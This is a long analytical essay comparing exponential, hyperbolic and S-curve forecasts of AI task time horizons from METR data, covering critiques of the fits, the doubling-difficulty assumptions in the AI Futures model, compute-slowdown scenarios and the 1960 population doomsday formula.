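Soon after METR published GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025, a contributor to an online forum claimed that a hyperbola fitted METR's data better than an exponential. The idea came from physics, where some quantities grow as a power of 1/(T − t) as a system approaches a critical point at time T. The contributor expected a measure of technological progress to grow the same way before a singularity, by which they meant only that AI could do any task a professional software engineer can.

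| q | Date of the singularity | Time from a one-month horizon to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | about a day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The fit kept improving until q reached 40, but the author capped it at 3. This was partly because such exponents are usually close to 1 in physics, and partly because the author assumed AI would be able to do tasks of any length within a few months of managing month-long ones.

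The horizon was doubling about every four and a half months at the time. At that rate, the formula implies that raising q by 1 delays the singularity by about six and a half months, which is consistent with the gaps of 6 to 6.5 months between the dates in the table. The predicted date therefore depended on the doubling time in the data and the author's choice of q. With q at 40, the singularity would have been more than twenty years away. A hyperbola with a q that large is almost an exponential over the period of the data, so the better fit at larger values of q was a sign that the data didn't favour a sharp acceleration.

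The comparison with the exponential also contained a mistake, which another contributor found in the published code. The author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared the two fits by their errors in the horizons.

The two methods give very different weights to the same data. Suppose a curve predicts four seconds instead of two for GPT-2, and two hours instead of one for a recent model. Both predictions are off by a factor of two, so the errors are equal on a logarithmic scale. When the errors are measured in hours and squared, the recent model's is about three million times larger. An exponential fitted to logarithms is chosen to keep the percentage errors small for every model, including the oldest, so it will usually do badly when scored by squared error in hours, which depends almost entirely on the newest models.

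In the original comparison, the exponential had a total squared error of 1.29 and the hyperbola with q = 2 had 0.21. When the critic fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential's error was 0.107, while the hyperbola's was 0.141 in a first check and 0.209 in a fuller one. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The original author agreed and corrected the post.

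The critic didn't claim to have shown that growth is exponential. A double exponential fitted the data almost as well and implied much faster future growth. An S-curve, which has more adjustable parameters, had a smaller error than either and implied much slower growth.

### The forecasts against later models

The published fits are detailed enough to calculate what each curve predicted for models released later. The table gives horizons in hours and places Mythos Preview at the end of March 2026.

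| | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected exponential | 3.9 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Hyperbola, q = 1 | no value | no value | no value |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 6.4 | 21 | about 130 |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 5.0 | 10 | 19 |
| METR's estimate | 5.3 | 12 | at least 16 |
| METR's 95% interval | 2.8 to 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 8.5 to 55 |

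The hyperbola with q = 1 predicted a singularity that did not happen. Opus 4.5 came out later in the same month as the predicted date, and even the top of its interval was well within the range of METR's tasks.

The hyperbola with q = 3 came closer to METR's estimates than the corrected exponential. This isn't strong evidence for the hyperbola, because the curves were based on METR's original suite and the later estimates on the expanded one, where GPT-5's horizon is 55 per cent longer. Raising every prediction by 55 per cent puts both curves within METR's intervals for all three models. In spring 2026, METR's data were therefore consistent with both steady exponential growth and a hyperbola that would become infinite that November.

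The suite that METR used in spring 2026 also had no task longer than 30 hours. The q = 2 curve passed 30 hours around 20 February 2026, eleven weeks before its singularity, and the q = 3 curve did so around 3 May, more than six months before its singularity. An AI with a horizon of 100 hours and one with an infinite horizon would both have completed nearly every task, and METR would have reported a lower bound for either. The suite could therefore refute a singularity, if models still failed many of its tasks, but could not confirm one. METR reported such a lower bound for Mythos Preview when it added the model to its chart on 8 May 2026, two days after the date of the q = 2 singularity.

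The Epoch Capabilities Index is a check that doesn't depend on the length of METR's tasks. If the index and time horizons show essentially the same progress, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a singularity in one should appear in the other. By early September 2026, the q = 3 curve had reached about 580 hours, eight doublings above its value for GPT-5. At roughly five index points per doubling, the best score should have risen by about 40 points since GPT-5's release, but at its actual rate of about 15 points a year, it rose by about 16.

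Other evidence from that autumn is consistent with this. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed most of the company's own four-to-eight-hour tasks. Five days after the q = 3 date, Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's newest tests. Neither result tests the curve directly, because real work and philosophy differ from METR's software tasks. But an AI that could do anything a software engineer can do should not fail most of OpenAI's tasks.

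These three failed dates don't rule out hyperbolic growth. The q = 5 fit puts the singularity in December 2027, and anyone can still defend the hypothesis by choosing a larger q, but each increase in q makes the curve harder to distinguish from an exponential.

### Four curves that fit equally well

Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used a method designed for school exams. The method estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss then tried four shapes for how ability grows over time. Ability behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

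All four shapes fitted METR's data about equally well. The table shows when AI would reach a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks of two lengths under each shape, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Growth of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
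| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic curve give dates ten months apart for one-month tasks and 31 months apart for 125-year tasks. The S-curve almost never reaches either length, so the choice of shape matters far more than the uncertainty within each row. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's human timings as exact.

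The fitted power law grew faster than an exponential, although the formula also allows slower growth. The S-curve, which levels off, fitted the same data equally well, so the power law's fit is not strong evidence of acceleration.

Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible dates, called the prior, then uses the data to make some more likely and others less. Moss's estimate of the singularity date barely moved from the prior. Someone who began by thinking that every year from 2030 to 2050 was equally likely would still have almost no reason to prefer one over another. The data also don't make a singularity less likely.

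Two people who work with METR replied. One noted that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the best fits over the whole period would be a straight line and a power law that grows only slightly faster. Moss refitted the curves with the older models included. The four shapes still fitted about equally well, but no single smooth curve fitted the change of pace in 2024 well.

In their replies, METR researchers also disputed Moss's claim that METR's 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too long. Moss had argued that METR calculates success on a task of average difficulty for its length, although people care about success on a task picked at random. The researchers answered that their method is closer to the latter, and Moss accepted that the description had been wrong. One of the researchers, a statistician, had built a similar model and got 80 per cent horizons about twice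 as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were shorter because Moss had included tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated, which makes difficulty seem more variable than it is.

This argument affects estimates of what AI can do today but has little bearing on a singularity. If every horizon is ten times too long, C is ten times too large, but the singularity date T doesn't change.

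### A curve or a bend?

The change of pace in 2024 suggests that growth may not follow a smooth curve. Around that time, developers began training models to reason step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this explains the acceleration by fitting eight curves to four measures of capability, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. It fitted them using only earlier models, then checked their predictions for models released over the next six months. This is a harder test than fitting existing data, because an overly flexible curve can fit existing data well but tends to predict badly.

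Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines with a jump between them, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On METR's measure, this means a slower exponential followed by a faster one, with no singularity. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine the exact rate of growth.

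One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, which Epoch AI fitted to the logarithm of the horizon. It accelerates much more sharply than the hyperbola in the August 2025 forecast, C/(T − t)^q. Each time the remaining time halves, the forecast's curve gains q doublings, whereas the total number of doublings on Epoch AI's curve doubles. A poor result for Epoch AI's curve would therefore not rule out the forecast's.

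The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions, though it had only about a year of data on this measure from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A general feedback loop in AI research would probably speed up progress in other areas too.

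*METR Time Horizons* suggests that the faster exponential might be temporary. It estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the change to developers rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers can multiply that amount quickly only while it is a small part of their total computing power, so the paper predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The Epoch index had shown no sign of a slowdown by autumn 2026.

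If AI is speeding up its own development, there should be further accelerations after the one in 2024. METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence of another. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the difference.

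Suppose this is part of a hyperbola. The midpoints of the two periods are about 16 months apart. If the pace doubled between them, the time left until the singularity halved. That leaves another 16 months after the second midpoint, April 2026, and puts the singularity in August 2027. But METR's interval for the speedup runs from 1.3 to 3. A speedup of 3 would put the singularity in December 2026, and a speedup of 1.3 would put it in September 2030.

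A single jump in the pace of progress would produce the same measured speedup without leading to a singularity. TheZvi concedes that the public models alone are consistent with one step up at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. The case for continuing acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. METR's finding is still stronger evidence than another curve fitted to time horizons would be, because it includes information about the cause. To distinguish continuing acceleration from a single jump, METR would need to find that the pace had risen again over a later period.

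### An S-curve with a ceiling of four hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's data to draw the opposite conclusion. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found that the curve had passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but placed the inflection point far in the future.

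Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. However, they fitted their curve to the raw horizons and measured both errors on that scale, while METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. They acknowledge that this is unfair, that their curve has more parameters, and that they tested it only on the data they had used to fit it. The August 2025 comparison, which favoured a hyperbola six months earlier, had the same kind of mismatch.

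Later models provide a much better test. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The longest horizons on the original suite were about two hours around the inflection point in June 2025, so the ceiling was roughly four hours. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the dataset, scored 4 hours 49 minutes on that suite, but its interval was too wide for the result to be conclusive. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours, and even the lowest of its alternative calculations for that model gives 5 hours 20 minutes. For Mythos Preview, the bottom of the interval is more than twice the ceiling.

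Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this episode to argue more broadly that every exponential must level off eventually, but not necessarily just when someone analyses it. Forecasters predicted year after year that solar installations were about to level off, but growth continued.

The essay suggests that people who don't understand what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, the trend is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent. But the estimate depends on when the trend began. If the relevant trend is the faster one that started with reasoning models in 2024, it is only about two years old, and the chance rises to 50 per cent. The rule is useful against confident predictions that progress is about to stop, but it is too crude to distinguish exponential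 from hyperbolic growth.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points can look exponential for a long time, then level off after the last inflection point. In this model, progress continues only if someone keeps finding new methods as the old ones stop yielding gains.

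In their fit, the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stayed close to METR's original exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. By then, both curves were too low. Starting from GPT-5's 2.3 hours, a doubling time of seven months gives about seven hours by July 2026, less than half the lower bound METR had given Mythos Preview months earlier. This doesn't rule out the general idea, because a new method may have arrived in the meantime. But if a new method can explain every predicted plateau that fails to appear, the model can't predict when progress will stop.

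Forecasters who expected exponential growth to continue have missed in the same direction, as Cotra did with her forecast for 2026.

### Horizons measured against people

Some people who expect a singularity think METR's measure hides it. METR measures the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50 per cent, but people fail at long tasks too. The contractors METR timed completed about half of the 98-minute tasks and, on a fitted curve, about 22 per cent of the 16-hour ones. In early 2026, one analyst therefore proposed defining the horizon instead as the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to that of the contractors.

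For both people and AI, the logarithm of the odds of success is roughly a + b log₂(d), where d is the length of the task and b is negative because longer tasks are harder. The two curves cross at

d = 2^((a_h − a)/(b − b_h))

where a_h and b_h are the human values. For GPT-5, the crossing comes at about four and a half hours, although its 50 per cent horizon on the same data is only 2.3 hours. Below the crossing point GPT-5 is more reliable than the contractors, and above it the contractors are more reliable.

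This horizon can become infinite more easily than METR's can. METR's would be infinite only if longer tasks were no harder for AI than shorter ones, so that b was zero. The crossing point becomes infinite as soon as the AI's success rate declines no faster with task length than people's, because b − b_h is then zero. Gradual improvement in b could bring this about on a definite date. The analyst found that the new horizon was doubling every 1.9 months and fitted a hyperbola in which AI reaches the human level at all task lengths in about September 2026.

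Opus 4.5 seemed to confirm the forecast early. Its value of b was −0.40, compared with −0.38 for people, and its horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in the same month, had a horizon of 440 minutes.

The analyst warned against taking the 800,000-year figure literally. If people had completed 50 per cent of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22 per cent, Opus 4.5's horizon would have been 36 minutes. METR itself considers its human success rates unreliable because the contractors had too little incentive to persevere with hard tasks.

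The trend in b is also weak. Time explains only about 30 per cent of its variation even among OpenAI's models, and a critic noted that b rises and falls from one model to the next. In the analyst's own statistical comparison, an exponential did better than a hyperbola for METR's ordinary horizon. The hyperbola did better for the new one, but only with GPT-2 and GPT-3 left out, and the analyst cautioned that the result was sensitive to such choices.

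A more basic problem is that an infinite horizon would mean little. On the fitted curve, the contractors would complete only about 7 per cent of 160-hour tasks. An AI that completed 8 per cent of them, and stayed slightly ahead at every other length, would have an infinite horizon while failing at almost every month-long project. The proposal does correct an oddity in METR's measure, since AI shouldn't have to be more reliable than people to count as human-level. But its singularity is the point at which the AI and human curves stop crossing, and AI could pass that point without its abilities improving any faster than before.

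### When the tasks bend the curve

Every fit so far assumes that doubling a task's length adds about the same difficulty at every length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by letting METR's data determine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

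Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard method did, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. It moved some of those horizons outside METR's original 95 per cent intervals. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall, but their result means a model's position on the chart depends partly on how the difficulty of METR's tasks happens to vary with length.

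The same effect could make steady progress look like either a singularity or a plateau. Suppose AI's ability rises by the same amount every month. If tasks of 30 to 300 hours differ as little in difficulty as tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the horizon will pass through that range in a few months and its growth could look hyperbolic. If the longer tasks get steeply harder instead, the horizon will stall and its growth could look like an S-curve.

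Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the steady relationship up to 30 hours should continue for longer tasks. Exponential and hyperbolic forecasts therefore both need an assumption about how much harder it is to go from a week-long task to a month-long one than from an hour to four hours. The tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed are too short to test this assumption. The far longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update could begin to test it, though METR has only estimated how long they would take people.

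## How much do forecasts depend on whether each doubling gets easier or harder?

Forecasting when AI will complete year-long projects requires an assumption about how much harder they are than the day-long tasks METR has timed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) expresses this assumption as a single number, the doubling-difficulty factor d, which is the effort needed for each doubling of the time horizon divided by the effort needed for the previous one. If d is 0.9, each doubling takes 10 per cent less effort than the last, and if d is 1.1, each takes 10 per cent more.

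The effect is easiest to see when effort is measured in calendar time. Suppose an AI's horizon is one hour and the first doubling takes four months. The table shows how many months the AI needs to reach longer horizons, where a month of work is 167 hours and a year is 2,000.

| d | One month | Ten years | 130 years | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19 | 24 | 25 | 27 |
| 0.92 | 23 | 35 | 39 | 50 |
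| 0.99 | 29 | 54 | 66 | 400 |
| 1 | 30 | 57 | 72 | never |
| 1.1 | 41 | 116 | 182 | never |

Ten doublings take 40 months if d is 1 and 64 months if d is 1.1. If d is below 1, all the doublings together take 1/(1 − d) times as long as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date, T. The horizon then follows the hyperbola C/(T − t)^q, where d = 2^(−1/q), so q is about 4.3 when d is 0.85 and about 8.3 when d is 0.92. METR's measurements are too imprecise to distinguish such values of d reliably from each other or from 1.

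The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula 1/(1 − d). A critic who reviewed the code of an earlier version of the model pointed out that, oddly, an AI with a nanosecond horizon would therefore reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one with a 15-minute horizon, if both had the same doubling time and the same d.

When d is low, the choice of a sufficient horizon also matters little. The horizon grows from one month to 130 years in less than seven months if d is 0.85, three and a half years if d is 1, and almost twelve years if d is 1.1.

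### From effective compute to dates

The AI Futures model applies d to effective compute rather than calendar time. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by software efficiency, so it rises when developers use more chips or find better algorithms. If d is 0.92, each doubling of the horizon requires 8 per cent fewer doublings of effective compute than the last.

Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and the horizon again starts at one hour and first doubles in four months. If d is 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite after about 15 doublings of effective compute, or a 44,000-fold increase. This takes 50 months, as in the table. If effective compute stopped growing after a thousandfold increase, the horizon would stop at just under three working years. If AI sped up research instead, the horizon would become infinite sooner.

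Rising difficulty therefore enters the model in two places. The exponent β in Jones's equation determines how quickly software gets harder to improve, and d determines how much improvement the next doubling of the horizon requires. Horizons can accelerate even when d is 1 if AI speeds up research enough, and they can slow down even when d is 0.9 if chips or ideas run short.

The model uses horizons to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It extends METR's trend for 80 per cent horizons until they reach a length the forecaster considers sufficient. It then simulates how quickly a company would reach the required effective compute as AI does more of the coding. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, puts the sufficient horizon at about 125 years. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo uses a lower value.

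### How far the dates move

In the December 2025 version of the model, d is 0.92 by default. The next table compares forecasts where d is below 1 with forecasts where d is 1. The first row comes from the model that accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the same group in April 2025, and the other rows come from the December version.

| Settings | Milestone | d below 1 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
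| April 2025 model | Superhuman coder | January 2027 | September 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's | Automated coder | 2029 | 2034 |
| Default | Superintelligence | July 2034 (d = 0.92) | after 2045 |
| Chosen to match *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | December 2027 (d = 0.85) | November 2034 |

The last two rows come from a reader who tried different values on the model's website. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Kwa, makes the same criticism of the forecast for the automated coder, whose arrival date can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on d.

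The effect is this large partly because the model assumes that growth in computing power and research staff will slow down. If an automated coder needs more effective compute, the company reaches that level later, when each further increase takes longer.

The current doubling time can matter as much as d. Raising d from its default to 0.99 moves the forecast for an automated coder to January 2040, and lengthening the current doubling time to nine and a half months gives a date within a month of that. With Kokotajlo's other settings and a current doubling time of about four months, the forecast is 2030 even if d is 1. METR's horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023. The latest dates in the table therefore require the recent pace to slow, as well as a d of at least 1.

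### Does the horizon have to become infinite?

Kokotajlo prefers a d below 1 mainly on theoretical grounds. If an AI eventually outperformed people at coding tasks of every length, a company would never do better to hire a person for a longer task, so in that sense the AI's horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth would keep the horizon finite on every date, so reaching an infinite horizon would require faster-than-exponential growth at some point. Kwa and colleagues had already written, in an appendix to METR's original study, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have an "infinite" horizon, though they added that this wouldn't make it arbitrarily capable.

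Kokotajlo illustrates the argument with a simple model, which he discussed with a physicist on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which built the forecasting model. In his simple model, people and AI both achieve more the longer they spend on a task, but AI starts ahead and gains less from each further hour. Suppose a person earns one point an hour, while an AI starts with ten points and earns half a point an hour. The person catches up after 20 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI earned 0.75 points an hour, the person would need 40 hours, and at 0.9 points, 100 hours. If the AI earned a full point an hour, the person would never catch up.

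Whether this gives a d below 1 depends on how the AI improves. If its hourly rate rises by 0.05 points a month, the horizon doubles in five months, doubles again in two and a half, and becomes infinite after ten, so d is 0.5. But if the gap between the two rates halves every five months, the horizon doubles every five months forever, and d is 1. Kokotajlo's account explains how steady improvement could produce an infinite horizon, but only on the assumption that AI fully catches up with people on long tasks by some date.

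*AI 2027* also argued that long tasks may require few skills that medium ones don't. For example, an AI that reliably completes ten-year projects would need to learn little more to complete 160-year ones. *AI 2027* guessed that going from one week to one year might be half as hard as going from one hour to one week. Each of those steps is between five and six doublings, so the guess implies a d of about 0.87.

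The critic who reviewed their code doubted this even for people. An amateur can often do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job may need someone with years of experience. Language models also have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Both sides are relying on intuition, since nobody has measured the difference. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks suggests d may not be constant.

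*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a more concrete case about software whose correctness is easy to check. An AI can write tests, notice when its program fails them and try again, so a mistake rarely ruins the project. Redwood argues that an AI that keeps noticing and correcting its mistakes can have an infinite horizon, and that 50 per cent horizons on such tasks are already growing super-exponentially. If this is right, d could be well below 1 for some kinds of programming while remaining close to 1 for work that is harder to check.

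### Why the horizon might stay finite

Suppose an AI makes an irreparable mistake once in every 1,000 hours of work on average. By Ord's half-life formula, its horizon is 693 hours, or about four months. If it makes such a mistake only once in a million hours, its horizon is almost 350 working years, which is still finite. People make irreparable mistakes too, so this AI could outperform them at every length without having an infinite horizon on METR's measure. It would have one only on a measure that compares AI with people, such as the one proposed in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*

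An AI can greatly lengthen its horizon by checking and correcting its own work, but the horizon becomes infinite only if the AI catches every mistake that would otherwise be fatal. Catching 99 per cent of those mistakes makes the horizon 100 times as long, and catching 99.99 per cent makes it 10,000 times as long. *AI 2027* conceded that infinite horizons might never occur under METR's definition, but said that extremely long ones would still give some support to super-exponential growth.

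The reader who tested the model's settings distinguishes two reasons why AI fails at long tasks. A task may have many steps, which give the AI more chances to make a mistake, or it may require an idea that the AI isn't intelligent enough to find. More intelligence could remove the second obstacle all at once, and horizons would then grow very fast until random mistakes became the main cause of failure. On this view, d could be below 1 for a while and then return to 1. METR's long tasks both have more steps and require harder ideas, so we can't tell from its trend which obstacle matters more.

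The physicist on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that an AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. If a software engineer works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time programming, the longest programming task one person can complete is ten years. An AI that reliably did ten-year tasks would exceed any individual, and its horizon could keep doubling at a constant pace, just as chess programs kept improving after they passed people. Another commenter replied that some tasks may be beyond people however long they have, as many human tasks are beyond a mouse. Such tasks may exist, but METR couldn't include them in its measure because it would have no human time to assign to them.

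Kokotajlo accepted that one could reasonably combine exponential growth with a lower requirement for the automated coder. The choice of requirement can matter more than whether growth is super-exponential. In the calendar-time example, an AI with a d of 1 reaches a one-month horizon after 30 months, while one with a d of 0.92 takes 39 months to reach 130 years. Someone who rejects super-exponential growth but thinks a one-month horizon is enough should therefore expect automated coding sooner than someone who accepts a d of 0.92 and requires 130 years.

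Kwa agrees that there is a good argument for an infinite horizon eventually, but objects in a note for METR that there is little data on how super-exponential the growth will be, and that very long horizons aren't well defined. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the project alone. When Kwa wrote, METR's suite had no tasks with repeated human feedback, so it couldn't be used to choose between these meanings.

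According to Ord, even an infinite horizon would show only that an AI does the kinds of task in METR's suite with perfect reliability, however long they are. The AI might still be bad at learning from experience or at having original ideas, and another AI might solve much harder problems with far less computation. Ord also notes that horizons measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete, not how fast it works. A real singularity would require AI to take less and less time to build its successor, and a longer horizon therefore doesn't by itself bring one about.

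### When would the acceleration begin?

Even if METR's horizon eventually becomes infinite, d need not be below 1 now. Growth could remain exponential for years and accelerate only when AI is close to the human level on long tasks. Kokotajlo accepts that such a sudden jump is possible. He replies that nobody knows when it would happen, so its probability should rise smoothly over time, and a smooth super-exponential is one way to represent that. This is a sensible way to express uncertainty, but the resulting d is an average over possible futures, so nobody should expect to see it in successive doublings.

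Kokotajlo doesn't rely on the faster progress since 2024 either, because other benchmarks sped up too, including some with no reason to follow a curve that goes to infinity, and a temporary boost from reinforcement learning could also plausibly explain it. In December 2025 he considered it plausible, but not likely, that METR's trend was showing the upturn that theory predicts a year or two before the horizon becomes infinite. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton goes further and considers it unreasonable to give more than about 5 per cent weight to a super-exponential fit to METR's 50 per cent horizons. Hilton's claim is about existing measurements, so it could be true even if the horizon later becomes infinite.

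### Forecasting without d

Kwa's simpler model avoids the problem by leaving out time horizons. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Kwa models the share of AI research that AI can do as an S-curve that approaches but never reaches 100 per cent as effective compute grows exponentially. Kwa assumes that AI had automated between 25 and 50 per cent of research by January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that computing power will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The median forecast is that automation of AI research will reach 99 per cent in 2032.

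The model replaces d with another uncertain number, the increase in effective compute needed to go from 50 to 73 per cent automation. Kwa puts it between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. With software improving fivefold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so this step would take between 7 and 20 months. Going from 50 to 99 per cent would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Kwa finds that forecasts later than 2036 require both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty in software research. The range of forecasts is much narrower than the one d produces, but it depends on parameter values that he describes as educated guesses.

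Another advantage of automation is that researchers can measure it at today's level of AI, without deciding what a 130-year task is. One participant in a discussion of the two models supposed that AI had automated at most 20 per cent of research at the start of 2025 and 37.5 per cent a year later. The odds (the automated share divided by the rest) would then have risen from 0.25 to 0.6, or 2.4-fold. At that rate AI would automate 95 per cent of research around the end of 2029, so a date in the 2040s would be hard to defend even with d at 1.

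This is a useful check, but two uncertain points are a weak basis for a trend. If the share at the start of 2025 was 30 per cent instead of 20, the same calculation gives 2036.

### What slower growth in computing power would do

Past growth in horizons depended on developers using ever more computing power, which may become too expensive to continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separate the contributions of training computation and better algorithms. They assume that algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, with the computing power used for experiments as the only research input. Algorithmic efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as computing power. If training and experiments use constant shares of the total, the result is

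growth rate of horizon = γ (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing power

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. The 1 in brackets represents larger training runs, and λ/β represents better algorithms. If growth in computing power halves, growth in the horizon halves too, because algorithms also improve more slowly.

A constant γ is equivalent to a d of 1, since each doubling of the horizon then takes the same number of doublings of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes trained with the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, and a single slope accounted for 91 per cent of the variation within the groups they compared.

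The lines flattened somewhat at the top, which would imply a d above 1. This may be partly because the Llama developers used the same training data for every size of model, so the ratio of data to model size varied. Correcting for this raised the figure from 91 to 95 per cent. This is a more direct test of d than a curve fitted to release dates, and it doesn't support the AI Futures default of 0.92. But these models are far weaker than today's, and Whitfill and colleagues, who inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, don't consider the evidence decisive.

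They then applied their formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows around 2028. The 50 per cent horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80 per cent horizon reaches it seven years later than it would if the trend continued. The delay is longer for the 80 per cent horizon because that horizon starts shorter, so more of its doublings come after the slowdown.

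Newer models have progressed faster than these dates imply. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. One month is about 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, so at 131 days per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown. The formula also assumes a constant ratio between growth in horizons and growth in computing power, but horizons have grown faster since 2024. The slowdown could still delay year-long horizons, because AI would not reach those until autumn 2028 at the same pace.

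Assuming that computing power is the only research input also rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues describe a version in which research labour is also an input. Suppose λ/β is 1, labour and computing power have equal weight in research, and both have been growing at the same rate. If the growth rate of computing power then halves while labour keeps growing as before, the horizon's growth rate falls by three eighths instead of a half. If AI also doubles the growth rate of research labour, the horizon's growth rate falls by only an eighth.

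The effect of a slowdown also depends on d. In the calendar-time example, suppose effective compute grows half as fast after two years. The horizon then becomes infinite after 29 months instead of 27 if d is 0.85, and after 76 months instead of 50 if d is 0.92. If d is 1, reaching a 130-year horizon takes ten years instead of six.

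## What happened to earlier hyperbolic trends?

The best-known forecast of a finite-time singularity was about world population. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. Their formula predicted that world population would become infinite on that date. The date has now passed. A Greek newspaper article published that morning, Ta Nea's *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026), puts the population at about 8.2 billion.

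### Infinite population in 2026

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded, which produces an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the dangers around it. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N, and obtained

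N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. This is the hyperbola C/(T − t)^q with q almost exactly 1, so each doubling takes about half the time left before T. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and the typical error was about 7 per cent. The margin of error on T was five and a half years, so the choice of a Friday the 13th was a joke.

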